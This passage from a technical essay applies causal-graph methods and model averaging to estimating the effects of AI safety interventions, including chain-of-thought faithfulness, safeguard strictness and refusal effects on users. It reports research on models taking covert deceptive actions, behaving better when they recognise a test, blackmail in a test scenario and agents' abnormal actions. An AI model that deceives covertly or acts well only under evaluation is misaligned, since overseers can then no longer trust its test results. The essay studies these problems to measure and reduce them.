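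Mixture models give each group its own graph. *Bayesian graphical modeling for heterogeneous causal effects* (2021) also averages over the graphs and returns a separate effect for each case. In data on leukaemia patients, the effects of regulating proteins differed between groups. *Bayesian nonparametric mixtures of categorical directed graphs for heterogeneous causal inference* (2024) presents a mixture model for categorical data. But the 2021 method gives Markov equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood, so it could not separate deployments that differ only in the direction of the arrow between strictness and traffic.

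The same intervention can have opposite effects on different language models. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its response made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same prompt made qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. The average of the two effects, a fall of 6 points, is a poor prediction for either model.

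### How instruction, reasoning and answer are connected

The best-documented case of varying graphs concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, divided each exchange into an instruction, the reasoning and the answer. They distinguished four patterns:

- **Causal chain:** the instruction affects the reasoning, and only the reasoning affects the answer.
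- **Common cause:** the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. It is an explanation of an answer that the model reached in some other way.
- **Full connection:** the instruction and the reasoning both affect the answer directly.
- **Isolation:** neither affects the answer, which may come straight from the question or from memory.

"Instruction" here means the wording around the question, which the researchers could change while asking for the same thing.

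Bao and colleagues tested the arrow from reasoning to answer by keeping the instruction fixed and replacing the model's reasoning with either correct steps or incorrect ones. They created the errors by changing numbers at random in mathematical tasks and negating the last third of the statements in logical tasks. They tested the direct arrow from instruction to answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and either rewording the instruction or adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They drew an arrow wherever accuracy changed significantly at the 1% level.

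GPT-3.5 Turbo's causal structure differed between two tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was a causal chain. Errors in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while changes to the instruction made no significant difference. On addition, it followed the common-cause pattern. Errors in the reasoning hardly mattered, but a wrong hint cut accuracy from 78% to 23%.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to reasoning models, which produce a long "thinking" passage before they write out their steps. The new study randomised the thinking and the written steps separately, and counted an arrow from reasoning to answer if either affected the answer. Each study tested each of its models on six tasks.

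| Pattern | 2024 study, 24 model–task pairs | 2025 study, 30 pairs with ordinary models | 2025 study, 30 pairs with reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 4 (17%) | 9 (30%) | 19 (63%) |
| Common cause | 5 (21%) | 6 (20%) | 1 (3%) |
| Full connection | 10 (42%) | 7 (23%) | 9 (30%) |
| Isolation | 5 (21%) | 8 (27%) | 1 (3%) |

Among the reasoning models, the training method seems to matter most. QwQ-32B was trained mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, and DeepSeek-R1 was trained partly this way. Both showed a causal chain on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output showed one on only three of the tasks.

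The pattern also depends on the task. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 alone showed all four patterns across tasks. When Bao and colleagues supplied GPT-3.5 Turbo with correct reasoning, its accuracy rose from 74% to 100% on GSM8K but did not improve on addition. The study found an arrow from reasoning to answer in 58% of the 24 model-task pairs, but this share is a poor estimate of the probability that reasoning affects the answer for a particular model and task. A developer that reads a model's reasoning to catch harmful plans needs to know the pattern for that model and task.

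Not all of this variety is real. A missing arrow only means that a test found no significant effect. Errors in the reasoning removed 7.1% of GPT-4's correct answers on a logic test with 204 questions, and this counted as no arrow, while a wrong hint that removed 1.8% of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers on 500 additions counted as an arrow. Seven of the 24 pairs in the 2024 study have a different pattern in the 2025 study, including GPT-4 on GSM8K, which moved from causal chain to isolation. The 2025 study used fewer kinds of intervention, which may explain some of these changes.

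Model averaging would help here if the analyst applied it to each pair of model and task separately. The analyst could then assign a probability to each pattern for GPT-4's behaviour on the logic test, instead of reaching a verdict that depends on a significance threshold, and would still see the differences between models and tasks.

### Modularity and retraining

Modularity is the premise behind do(X = x), that an intervention changes one equation and leaves the others alone.

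Some interventions satisfy this premise almost by construction. For example, a filter outside the model can become stricter without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Dynamics within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaced one reasoning step at a time and let the unchanged model compute the later steps. Each step mainly affected the next one in models that reason in text, while many effects skipped over intermediate steps in models that reason in hidden states. Both causal graphs describe models with fixed weights.

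Retraining changes a model's weights, and the same weights produce its reasoning, its answers and any recognition that it is being tested. Adjusting them to improve one behaviour does nothing to keep the other structural equations fixed, unless the developer adds a penalty or training examples for that purpose.

Fu and colleagues observed such side effects when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, only on mathematics problems. On a reading-comprehension test of logic, the model's causal pattern went from full connection to isolation after 200 training steps, back to full connection after 1,000, and to a causal chain after 2,000. Some of these shifts are small changes across a significance threshold, but others are larger. The share of correct answers lost to a wrong hint fell from 11.2% to 1.5% on another logic test and rose from 7.2% to 20.4% on addition. An analyst could not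 have predicted these changes from a graph fitted to the original model.

A variable can stay the same while the equation it feeds into changes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones. In the Olmo 3 models, this direction barely changed in training after the first round of fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later versions. But pushing the activations along it affected how much the model wrote about being tested, and this effect grew with each training stage.

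The consequences for an estimate are easy to write down. Suppose that a model's conduct depends on a mediator A by the equation Y = a + bA before training and Y = a′ + b′A after it, while training moves the mediator from A to A′. The total change in conduct is

(a′ − a) + b(A′ − A) + (b′ − b)A′

If training were a modular intervention on the mediator, only the middle term would remain. The analyst can estimate a, b and A with data from the old model, but a′, b′ and A′ don't exist until the new model does. Modularity can be restored formally by adding training as a variable with an arrow into every variable whose equation it may alter. Estimating the effects along those arrows requires data from models with and without the training, which averaging over graphs of the old model can't replace.

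### Evaluation awareness as a mediator

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for judging safety training because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a study with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research in which awareness may have been a mediator of this kind. The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Then, in more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, they measured how often the models took covert actions, which are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort information relevant to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

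The models also became more aware of being tested, though the announcement gives no figure for the increase. Awareness also rose during ordinary capabilities training. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same in Olmo 3, which mentioned being tested much more often after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than before.

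Two causal graphs can explain the fall in covert actions:

Direct graph: training → conduct

Awareness graph: training → awareness → conduct, with a second arrow from test cues → awareness

In the direct graph, the model learns not to deceive. In the awareness graph, it learns to spot tests and is honest when it spots one. The following numbers are made up, apart from o3's two rates in the tests. Suppose that under the awareness graph a model never acts covertly when it is aware of a test, and does so 16.25% of the time when it is not. If training raises awareness in the tests from 20% to 97.5%, the rate of covert actions there is

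Before: 0.80 × 16.25% = 13%

After: 0.025 × 16.25% = 0.4%

In deployment there are no cues, so the model is never aware of a test and training makes no difference.

| Covert actions | Test, before | Test, after | Deployment, before | Deployment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct graph | 13% | 0.4% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Awareness graph | 13% | 0.4% | 16.25% | 16.25% |

Both graphs fit the test results perfectly. Weighting them equally would give an average rate of 8.3% for the trained model in deployment, which neither graph predicts.

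The assumption that deployment lacks cues is nearly true. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. References to being in an alignment test appeared in the model's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

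Unlike graphs 1 and 2 for the safeguard, these two graphs are not Markov equivalent if the researchers can measure awareness. The awareness graph predicts that, among test runs in which the model is unaware, covert actions will be as common after training as before it, whereas the direct graph predicts that they will be much rarer. The comparison fails if the measure of awareness is unreliable. For example, if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, some of the runs counted as unaware are aware ones, and an effect through awareness will look like a direct effect. The comparison also fails if something else, such as an especially contrived scenario, affects both awareness and conduct.

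OpenAI therefore intervened on the models' reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the researchers added thoughts about being tested and more common when they removed such thoughts. This is good evidence for the arrow from awareness to conduct, but it does not rule out a direct arrow from training to conduct. OpenAI concludes that awareness may account for part of the improvement.

In conversations representative of real use, the training cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. This 55% reduction is smaller than the 97% reduction in o3's covert actions in the tests. A graph with both arrows would produce such a gap. However, OpenAI cautions against comparing the two results directly, because it measured deception differently and these conversations lack the complex situations of the main tests.

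### Why studies of awareness disagree

Other studies suggest that written mentions of being tested have little effect. Across 32,170 responses, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* found that test-related cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than mentions of testing in the reasoning did. This finding is only correlational, but Feng and colleagues intervened on an open-weight reasoning model.

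They identified neurons in QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive while the model wrote about being tested, and fixed them at their average values from other passages. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the mentions almost disappeared. The model also refused fewer harmful requests. Feng and colleagues considered three paths by which this could happen:

1. The model no longer reads its own statement that it is being tested.
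2. The model's unspoken awareness of the test weakens.
3. The neurons contribute directly to the internal signal for refusal, whether or not the model is aware of a test.

To isolate the third path, they repeated the intervention but left the neurons' contribution to the refusal signal intact. This restored about half of the lost refusals (48% to 57%, depending on the number of neurons). They then divided the rest according to whether the original response had mentioned a test. Losing that mention explained 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, and the uncertainty intervals included zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit for unspoken awareness, because other internal changes may have contributed.

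An intervention meant to lower awareness thus also acted on refusal directly, so it did not set one variable and leave the other equations unchanged. Similar direct effects could partly explain the results of other studies that changed activations. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such changes affected safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing an internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

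The findings of OpenAI and of Feng and colleagues are compatible because the two studies tested different things. OpenAI changed the text of the reasoning and measured covert actions, which a model may plan step by step as it reasons. Feng and colleagues changed neurons and measured refusals, which may depend more on the request itself. Their 4% to 10% is also a share of the total fall across all responses. Most responses to these benchmarks did not mention a test, so a mention could have a large effect where it occurs and still explain little of the total.

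The measured effect of a reasoning step also depends on how researchers edit it. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that sentences the model did not generate usually had effects near zero, because the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Replacement sentences sampled from the model had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail in the test scenario. A null result from inserting sentences the model did not generate is therefore weak evidence that an arrow is missing from the causal graph.

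Changing the prompt instead of the reasoning often has a large effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. A note stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias and increased mentions of testing in almost all the models that received it. But the note may have worked by making models aware of being tested without their saying so, or simply by acting as a request for careful behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 and qwen3-235B reacted in opposite ways, and neither mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts that drove those reactions.

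In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning to remove every detected mention of testing. The models still wrote the annotation more often in tests than in deployment, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on whether it is being tested even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing, but because these models were trained to behave differently in tests, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

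"Awareness" may not be a single variable. Heidari and colleagues used two measures, one internal and one based on the model's text, and their correlation was below 0.19 in all six models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found that different measures hardly varied together. The kind of test a model infers can also matter more than whether it infers one at all. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a capability test than when it treated them as a safety test.

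A causal graph for safety training should have separate variables for the cues in the prompt, unspoken recognition, written mentions and behavior. If the graph has only one variable for awareness, averaging over graphs could give a high probability to an arrow whose meaning differs between models.

### Feedback in deployment

After release, users adapt to a safeguard and operators respond to the new traffic, so the graph can have arrows in both directions between the safeguard's strictness and risky traffic. None of the averaging methods allows such a cycle. The usual remedy is to index each variable by time, so that strictness this week affects traffic next week and no arrow points backwards in time.

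To see what difference this makes, suppose that traffic in the safeguard example adjusts gradually:

Mₜ₊₁ = 0.5Mₜ + 0.3Xₜ + noise

Yₜ = −0.3125Xₜ + 0.6875Mₜ + noise

If the provider raises strictness by one standard deviation and keeps it there, the effect on harm is −0.31 in the first week, −0.11 in the second, 0.00 in the third and +0.05 in the fourth, and it eventually settles at +0.10. Because the effect moves from its value under graph 1 to its value under graph 2, an estimate has to state how long the intervention has lasted. If the logs record only long-run averages, the analyst can't recover the weekly steps and has only the cycle to work with.

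Logs can also become training data, in which case harmful answers from one month, or users' reactions to them, influence the weights of the next model. The coefficients need a time index too, because new weights can change any of the equations.

Behaviour can shift even while the same model is deployed. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments contributed to this variation, so feedback alone does not explain it. But a provider that compared misbehaviour rates in the months before and after a new model's release could easily mistake this variation for an effect of training.

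## What experiments on deployed models add

A provider could run a language model on the same prompt with and without a safeguard and compare the two answers directly. The provider would then seem not to need to infer a causal graph from logs.

*AgentGuard* (2026) compared a coding agent with and without 15 learned guardrails, and three reviewers judged the effect in each of 300 runs. In 129 runs, the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that the plain agent had taken, and in 100 of these the agent still completed all of its harmless work. The reviewers also found 32 adverse effects, most of them cases where the agent left harmless work undone. No operator chose where to switch the guardrails on, so differences in task risk cannot have confounded the comparison. But two runs of the same task can differ by chance, which may explain some of the 129 gains, as well as the seven runs in which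 an abnormal action appeared only with the guardrails. Running each task several times in both conditions would separate chance from the guardrails' effect.

Suppose the provider in the safeguard example reruns its logged requests at a stricter setting. The requests stay the same, so the share of risky traffic, M, cannot change with strictness, X. The comparison therefore estimates the direct effect on harmful output, Y, which is −0.31 under both graphs. The total effect is also −0.31 under graph 1, but it is +0.10 under graph 2. The reruns would correctly show that the safeguard reduces harmful output on the requests the provider already receives, but not how those requests would change under the stricter setting.

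OpenAI forecasts how a new model will behave by rerunning past conversations. As its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains, the company removes the old model's answer, has the new model write another, and counts undesired behaviour. Across several releases, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as large. Much of the error arose because the simulation did not fully match the real product. Changes in what users asked contributed less, which is mildly reassuring about reruns. However, OpenAI was comparing successive models, and users may react more strongly to a safeguard that starts refusing them.

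The provider can include users' reactions by setting strictness at random across deployments and keeping it fixed for some weeks. The difference in harmful output then estimates the total effect, and the provider doesn't need to know which graph is true.

### What randomisation leaves open

Researchers who cannot experiment on real users sometimes simulate them. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, with and without a system prompt adapted to that age group. Without the prompt, the chatbots overstepped limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often when the teenager pushed back on an answer. More than 80% of the chatbots showed an increase. A user's reaction can therefore change how much harm follows. But the researchers chose when the simulated teenagers pushed back, so the experiment cannot show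 whether stricter answers would make real teenagers push back more often.

The result of an experiment also depends on the outcome it measures. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% in one set of conditions but completed them at a rate of 41%, because outside controls blocked the rest. An experiment that switched such controls on and counted completed violations would find a large benefit, even if the model attempted as many as before. Automated judges can cause a similar problem. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a judge biased towards long answers, where more data make the estimate more precise but no less biased. Randomising the safeguard would not remove this bias either.

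Deployments can also affect one another. If users refused by a strict deployment take their requests to a lax one, the experiment makes the lax group's traffic riskier. The comparison then exaggerates the benefit to the provider of tightening the safeguard everywhere. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* studies platforms where humans and AI agents interact and nobody knows which accounts are human. In its simulated social network, standard analyses of a randomised trial missed the true effect on humans entirely.

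Some experiments are not possible. Kireyev points out that a trial of refusals requires deliberately answering risky prompts that the model would otherwise refuse. Nobody can run a trial on a model that is no longer in service. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface cannot change how readily the model refuses, and switching providers also changes the quality, style, speed and cost of the answers.

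### A natural experiment in chat logs

RAW, Kireyev's method, uses randomness that is already in the logs. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contain the same word-for-word request for a story about a cartoon character, and chance determined which one got the story and which nine got refusals.

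The outcome is whether the user sends another message. RAW estimates how much less often refused users continued than they would have if the model had answered:

1. A language model labels each first answer as a refusal or not.
2. A program turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and a moderation tool adds a risk score. The analysis leaves out prompts with almost no risk.
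3. From the content and risk score, machine-learning models predict e, the probability of a refusal, and q, the probability that the user continues after an answer. They make these predictions only for conversations they were not trained on.
4. Each conversation contributes one number, and the mean of these numbers is the estimated effect:

Refused: (c − q) / p

Answered: −(c − q) · e / ((1 − e) · p)

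Here c is 1 if the user continues and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of conversations with a refusal. In one of the nine conversations where GPT-4 Turbo refused the story, the user left. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 0.293, and p was 0.163, so this conversation contributed −0.293 / 0.163 = −1.80. The user who got the story left too, and that conversation contributed +2.24. The second formula corrects errors in q. If users who get an answer continue less often than predicted, a refusal costs less than the first formula alone implies. Averaged over all 36,410 conversations, the effect was −13.4 percentage points. (The paper's main text prints the formula for the average effect over all conversations, but its worked example uses the formulas given here.)

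This estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it is accurate if either of the two predictions, e or q, is right. It still assumes that prompt content and risk score capture everything that affects both refusal and continuing. It also needs prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, often so predictably that Kireyev could not estimate the effect precisely.

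Kireyev applied RAW to 15 models in public logs from 2023 to 2025, which gave 19 combinations of model and log. Thirteen combinations were precise enough to use, and seven of these showed a significant loss. The last column of the table uses only pairs of conversations with similar prompts and risk scores.

| Model and log | Effect of a refusal (percentage points) | 95% interval | Matched pairs only |
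|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | −30.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | −11.9 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | −12.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | −8.0 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o, extra sample of risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | −2.1 |

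Adjusting for the prompt makes a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b continued the conversation 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and not significant. Refusals were concentrated among risky prompts, and users who send them tend to leave early however the model responds.

The argument from chance is strongest for identical prompts. The main estimate also compares different prompts, so it depends more on the machine-learning models. The matched pairs are closer to a true experiment, and they give clearly different results for three of the seven combinations. GPT-4o's two rows come from different samples of conversations on the same platform. RAW leaves out the safe prompts in both samples, so the rows do not compare safe requests with risky ones. The rows' intervals overlap, so the gap between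 them is weak evidence for Kireyev's interpretation that the negative effect of a refusal depends partly on the users.

Kireyev's sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. It assumes that the confounder strongly affects whether the user leaves and multiplies the odds of a refusal by up to Γ in one conversation of a matched pair. It then finds the smallest Γ at which the result could lose significance. In six of the 13 combinations, that value was above 3, which Kireyev counts as strong. But two of the six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, showed no significant effect in the main analysis, so only four of the seven losses pass this test.

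RAW relies on one causal structure and does not average over alternatives. In the log that includes the Vicuna models, users could change how random the answers were, but their settings were not recorded. If persistent users chose different settings from other users, persistence would be a hidden common cause, affecting refusal through the settings and also affecting whether users continued.

RAW also measures what users do rather than how the model behaves, so for the safeguard it is evidence about the arrow from strictness to traffic. Among users who wrote again after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Graph 2 would predict this if strictness raises the share of risky requests. However, the comparison includes only users who stayed, and the refused users had sent riskier prompts to begin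 with.

### Testing a graph arrow by arrow

Experiments can also test the arrows of a graph one at a time. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, did this for the errors of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They used two collections of recorded runs, TRAIL and MAST, with labels for the errors in each run:

1. Draw a link from error A to error B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A.
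2. Remove links that add little to the prediction of errors, which leaves a graph without cycles.
3. For each remaining link, take runs with both errors, have a language model correct A, and rerun the later steps with the outputs of all tools held fixed.
4. Confirm the link if B is gone in more than 15% of the reruns in which the correction worked.

| | TRAIL | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 148 | 393 |
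| Links after step 1 | 27 | 43 |
| Links after step 2 | 13 | 23 |
| Confirmed links | 12 | 11 |
| Reruns with no verdict on B | 10% | 70% |

The MAST runs are recordings and cannot be restarted, so GPT-4o wrote the continuations. These usually did not show whether error B would have occurred, so the 12 unconfirmed MAST links may well be real.

The 12 confirmed TRAIL links are less certain than they look. Step 4 compares each rerun with an original run that was selected because it contained B. If an agent makes error B only some of the time, B will be missing from some reruns even without a correction, and the rule does not subtract these cases. One successful correction is also enough to confirm a link. A better test would rerun each case with and without the correction.

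Because the reruns hold the tools' outputs fixed, they measure only an error's direct effect through the agent's reasoning, much as rerunning old requests misses changes in traffic. Hou and colleagues also gave the links to language models that search for errors. In one comparison, four of the five open-weight models detected errors best when given both the confirmed links and strong unconfirmed ones. The researchers recommend using only the confirmed links to decide which errors to repair, since a link can help predict an error without being causal.

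Correcting one error at a time misses causes that act together. If two agents each send a wrong message and either message is enough to spoil the result, correcting just one does not help. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of corrections as well as single ones. Testing all of them took an average of 56 reruns per case. Using a graph of which messages depended on which, their method needed an average of 25 and still found every smallest successful repair in all 90 simulated cases that it was designed to handle. When they hid a random 10% of the graph's edges from the method, it found the complete set of repairs in only 55% of cases. Rerun experiments can therefore depend on a graph too, since it determines which corrections are worth testing.

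### Combining a small experiment with the logs

In the safeguard example, the provider can use an experiment to identify the graph and then estimate the effect from the logs. If the provider sets strictness at random in a few deployments, with the same spread as in the logs, graph 1 implies that M will have no relation to X, while graph 2 implies a slope of 0.6. Harmful output does not help to choose between the graphs, because both have the same equation for Y.

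If the graphs start out equally probable, each randomised deployment adds the following to the expected log odds in favour of the true graph:

If graph 2 is true: −½ ln(1 − 0.6²) = 0.22

If graph 1 is true: ½ [(1 + 0.6²) / (1 − 0.6²) − 1 + ln(1 − 0.6²)] = 0.34

Ten deployments therefore give expected log odds of 2.2 or 3.4, which correspond to odds of about 9 to 1 or 30 to 1. These are typical results, and the wrong graph would still come out ahead in roughly one experiment in eight. With fifty deployments, this would happen in about one experiment in 200.

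| Randomised deployments | True graph | Typical odds in its favour | Standard error from the experiment alone | Standard deviation after averaging with the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Graph 1 | 30 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 10 | Graph 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 50 | Graph 1 | 23 million to 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 50 | Graph 2 | 70,000 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Fifty randomised deployments are enough to identify the graph but give only a rough estimate of the effect, with a standard error of about 0.15. Once the graph is known, the 400 logged deployments give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. The provider would need about 400 randomised deployments to reach the same precision without the logs.

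Averaging helps most when the experiment is too small to be decisive. With odds of 9 to 1 in favour of graph 2, the averaged effect is 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The standard deviation was 0.21 without the experiment, and would be 0.35 without the logs.

This gain depends on the two graphs being the only candidates. In the earlier example of the useless safeguard, the apparent benefit comes from operators with skilled engineers. Randomised strictness would have no relation to traffic, so the experiment would favour graph 1. The logs would then give an effect of −0.31 with a standard error of 0.05, although the true effect is zero. The fifty randomised deployments alone would give an estimate near zero, but it would be so noisy that the provider would detect the conflict only about half the time. The provider should still compare the two estimates before combining them, and give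 more weight to the experimental one if they disagree.

If the population is mixed, with half of the deployments following each graph, the average effect is −0.11, but an experiment on fifty randomised deployments will often give strong odds for one graph or the other.

With more variables, a limited number of experiments may not be enough to identify the graph. In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), programs had to recover a graph using a fixed number of interventions. The best method reached an F1 score of 42.7% for the arrows. The best language model reached 31.7%, and a baseline that ignored the structure of the problem reached 23.6%.

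### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have averaged over causal graphs to estimate how a safety intervention changes an AI system's behaviour. Dhir and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and proteins. *CausalGuard* is not about AI guardrails, despite its name. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design for a safe AI system that would make predictions from a posterior over causal models, not a way to measure an intervention's effect.

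Developers do test their safeguards directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests of safeguards both singly and in combination, and reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to turn the results into estimates of the remaining risk. These tests could show whether averaging over graphs gives calibrated predictions:

1. Choose about 20 interventions that a provider can randomise and for which plausible graphs imply different effects. Kaptein's analysis implies that averaging has little to offer where the graphs agree.
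2. Before the experiments, publish the candidate graphs and their prior probabilities. Then use the logs to compute three 95% intervals for each intervention: one from averaging, one from the most probable graph, and the union over all candidate graphs.
3. Set each intervention at random across deployments, and wait long enough for users and operators to adapt.
4. Count how often each type of interval contains the measured effect, after widening the intervals to allow for the experiment's own error.
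5. Check the calibration of the graph probabilities as well.

Twenty interventions would be enough to detect a large difference in coverage. When the leading graph had a weight of 70%, the interval from that graph alone contained the true effect about 67% of the time. At that rate, the chance that 16 or fewer of 20 intervals contain the true effect is 94%, compared with less than 2% for a method with 95% coverage. Each experiment would need several hundred deployments, because with only fifty its own error would hide much of the difference between effects such as −0.31 and 0.10.

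OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking and checked them against real traffic afterwards. A provider could do the same for safeguards. If the averaged intervals missed too often, the fifth step would help find the cause. Wrong graph probabilities would point to the priors or the candidate set. If the probabilities were correct, that would point to the equations within each graph, which might, for example, wrongly assume that effects are linear.
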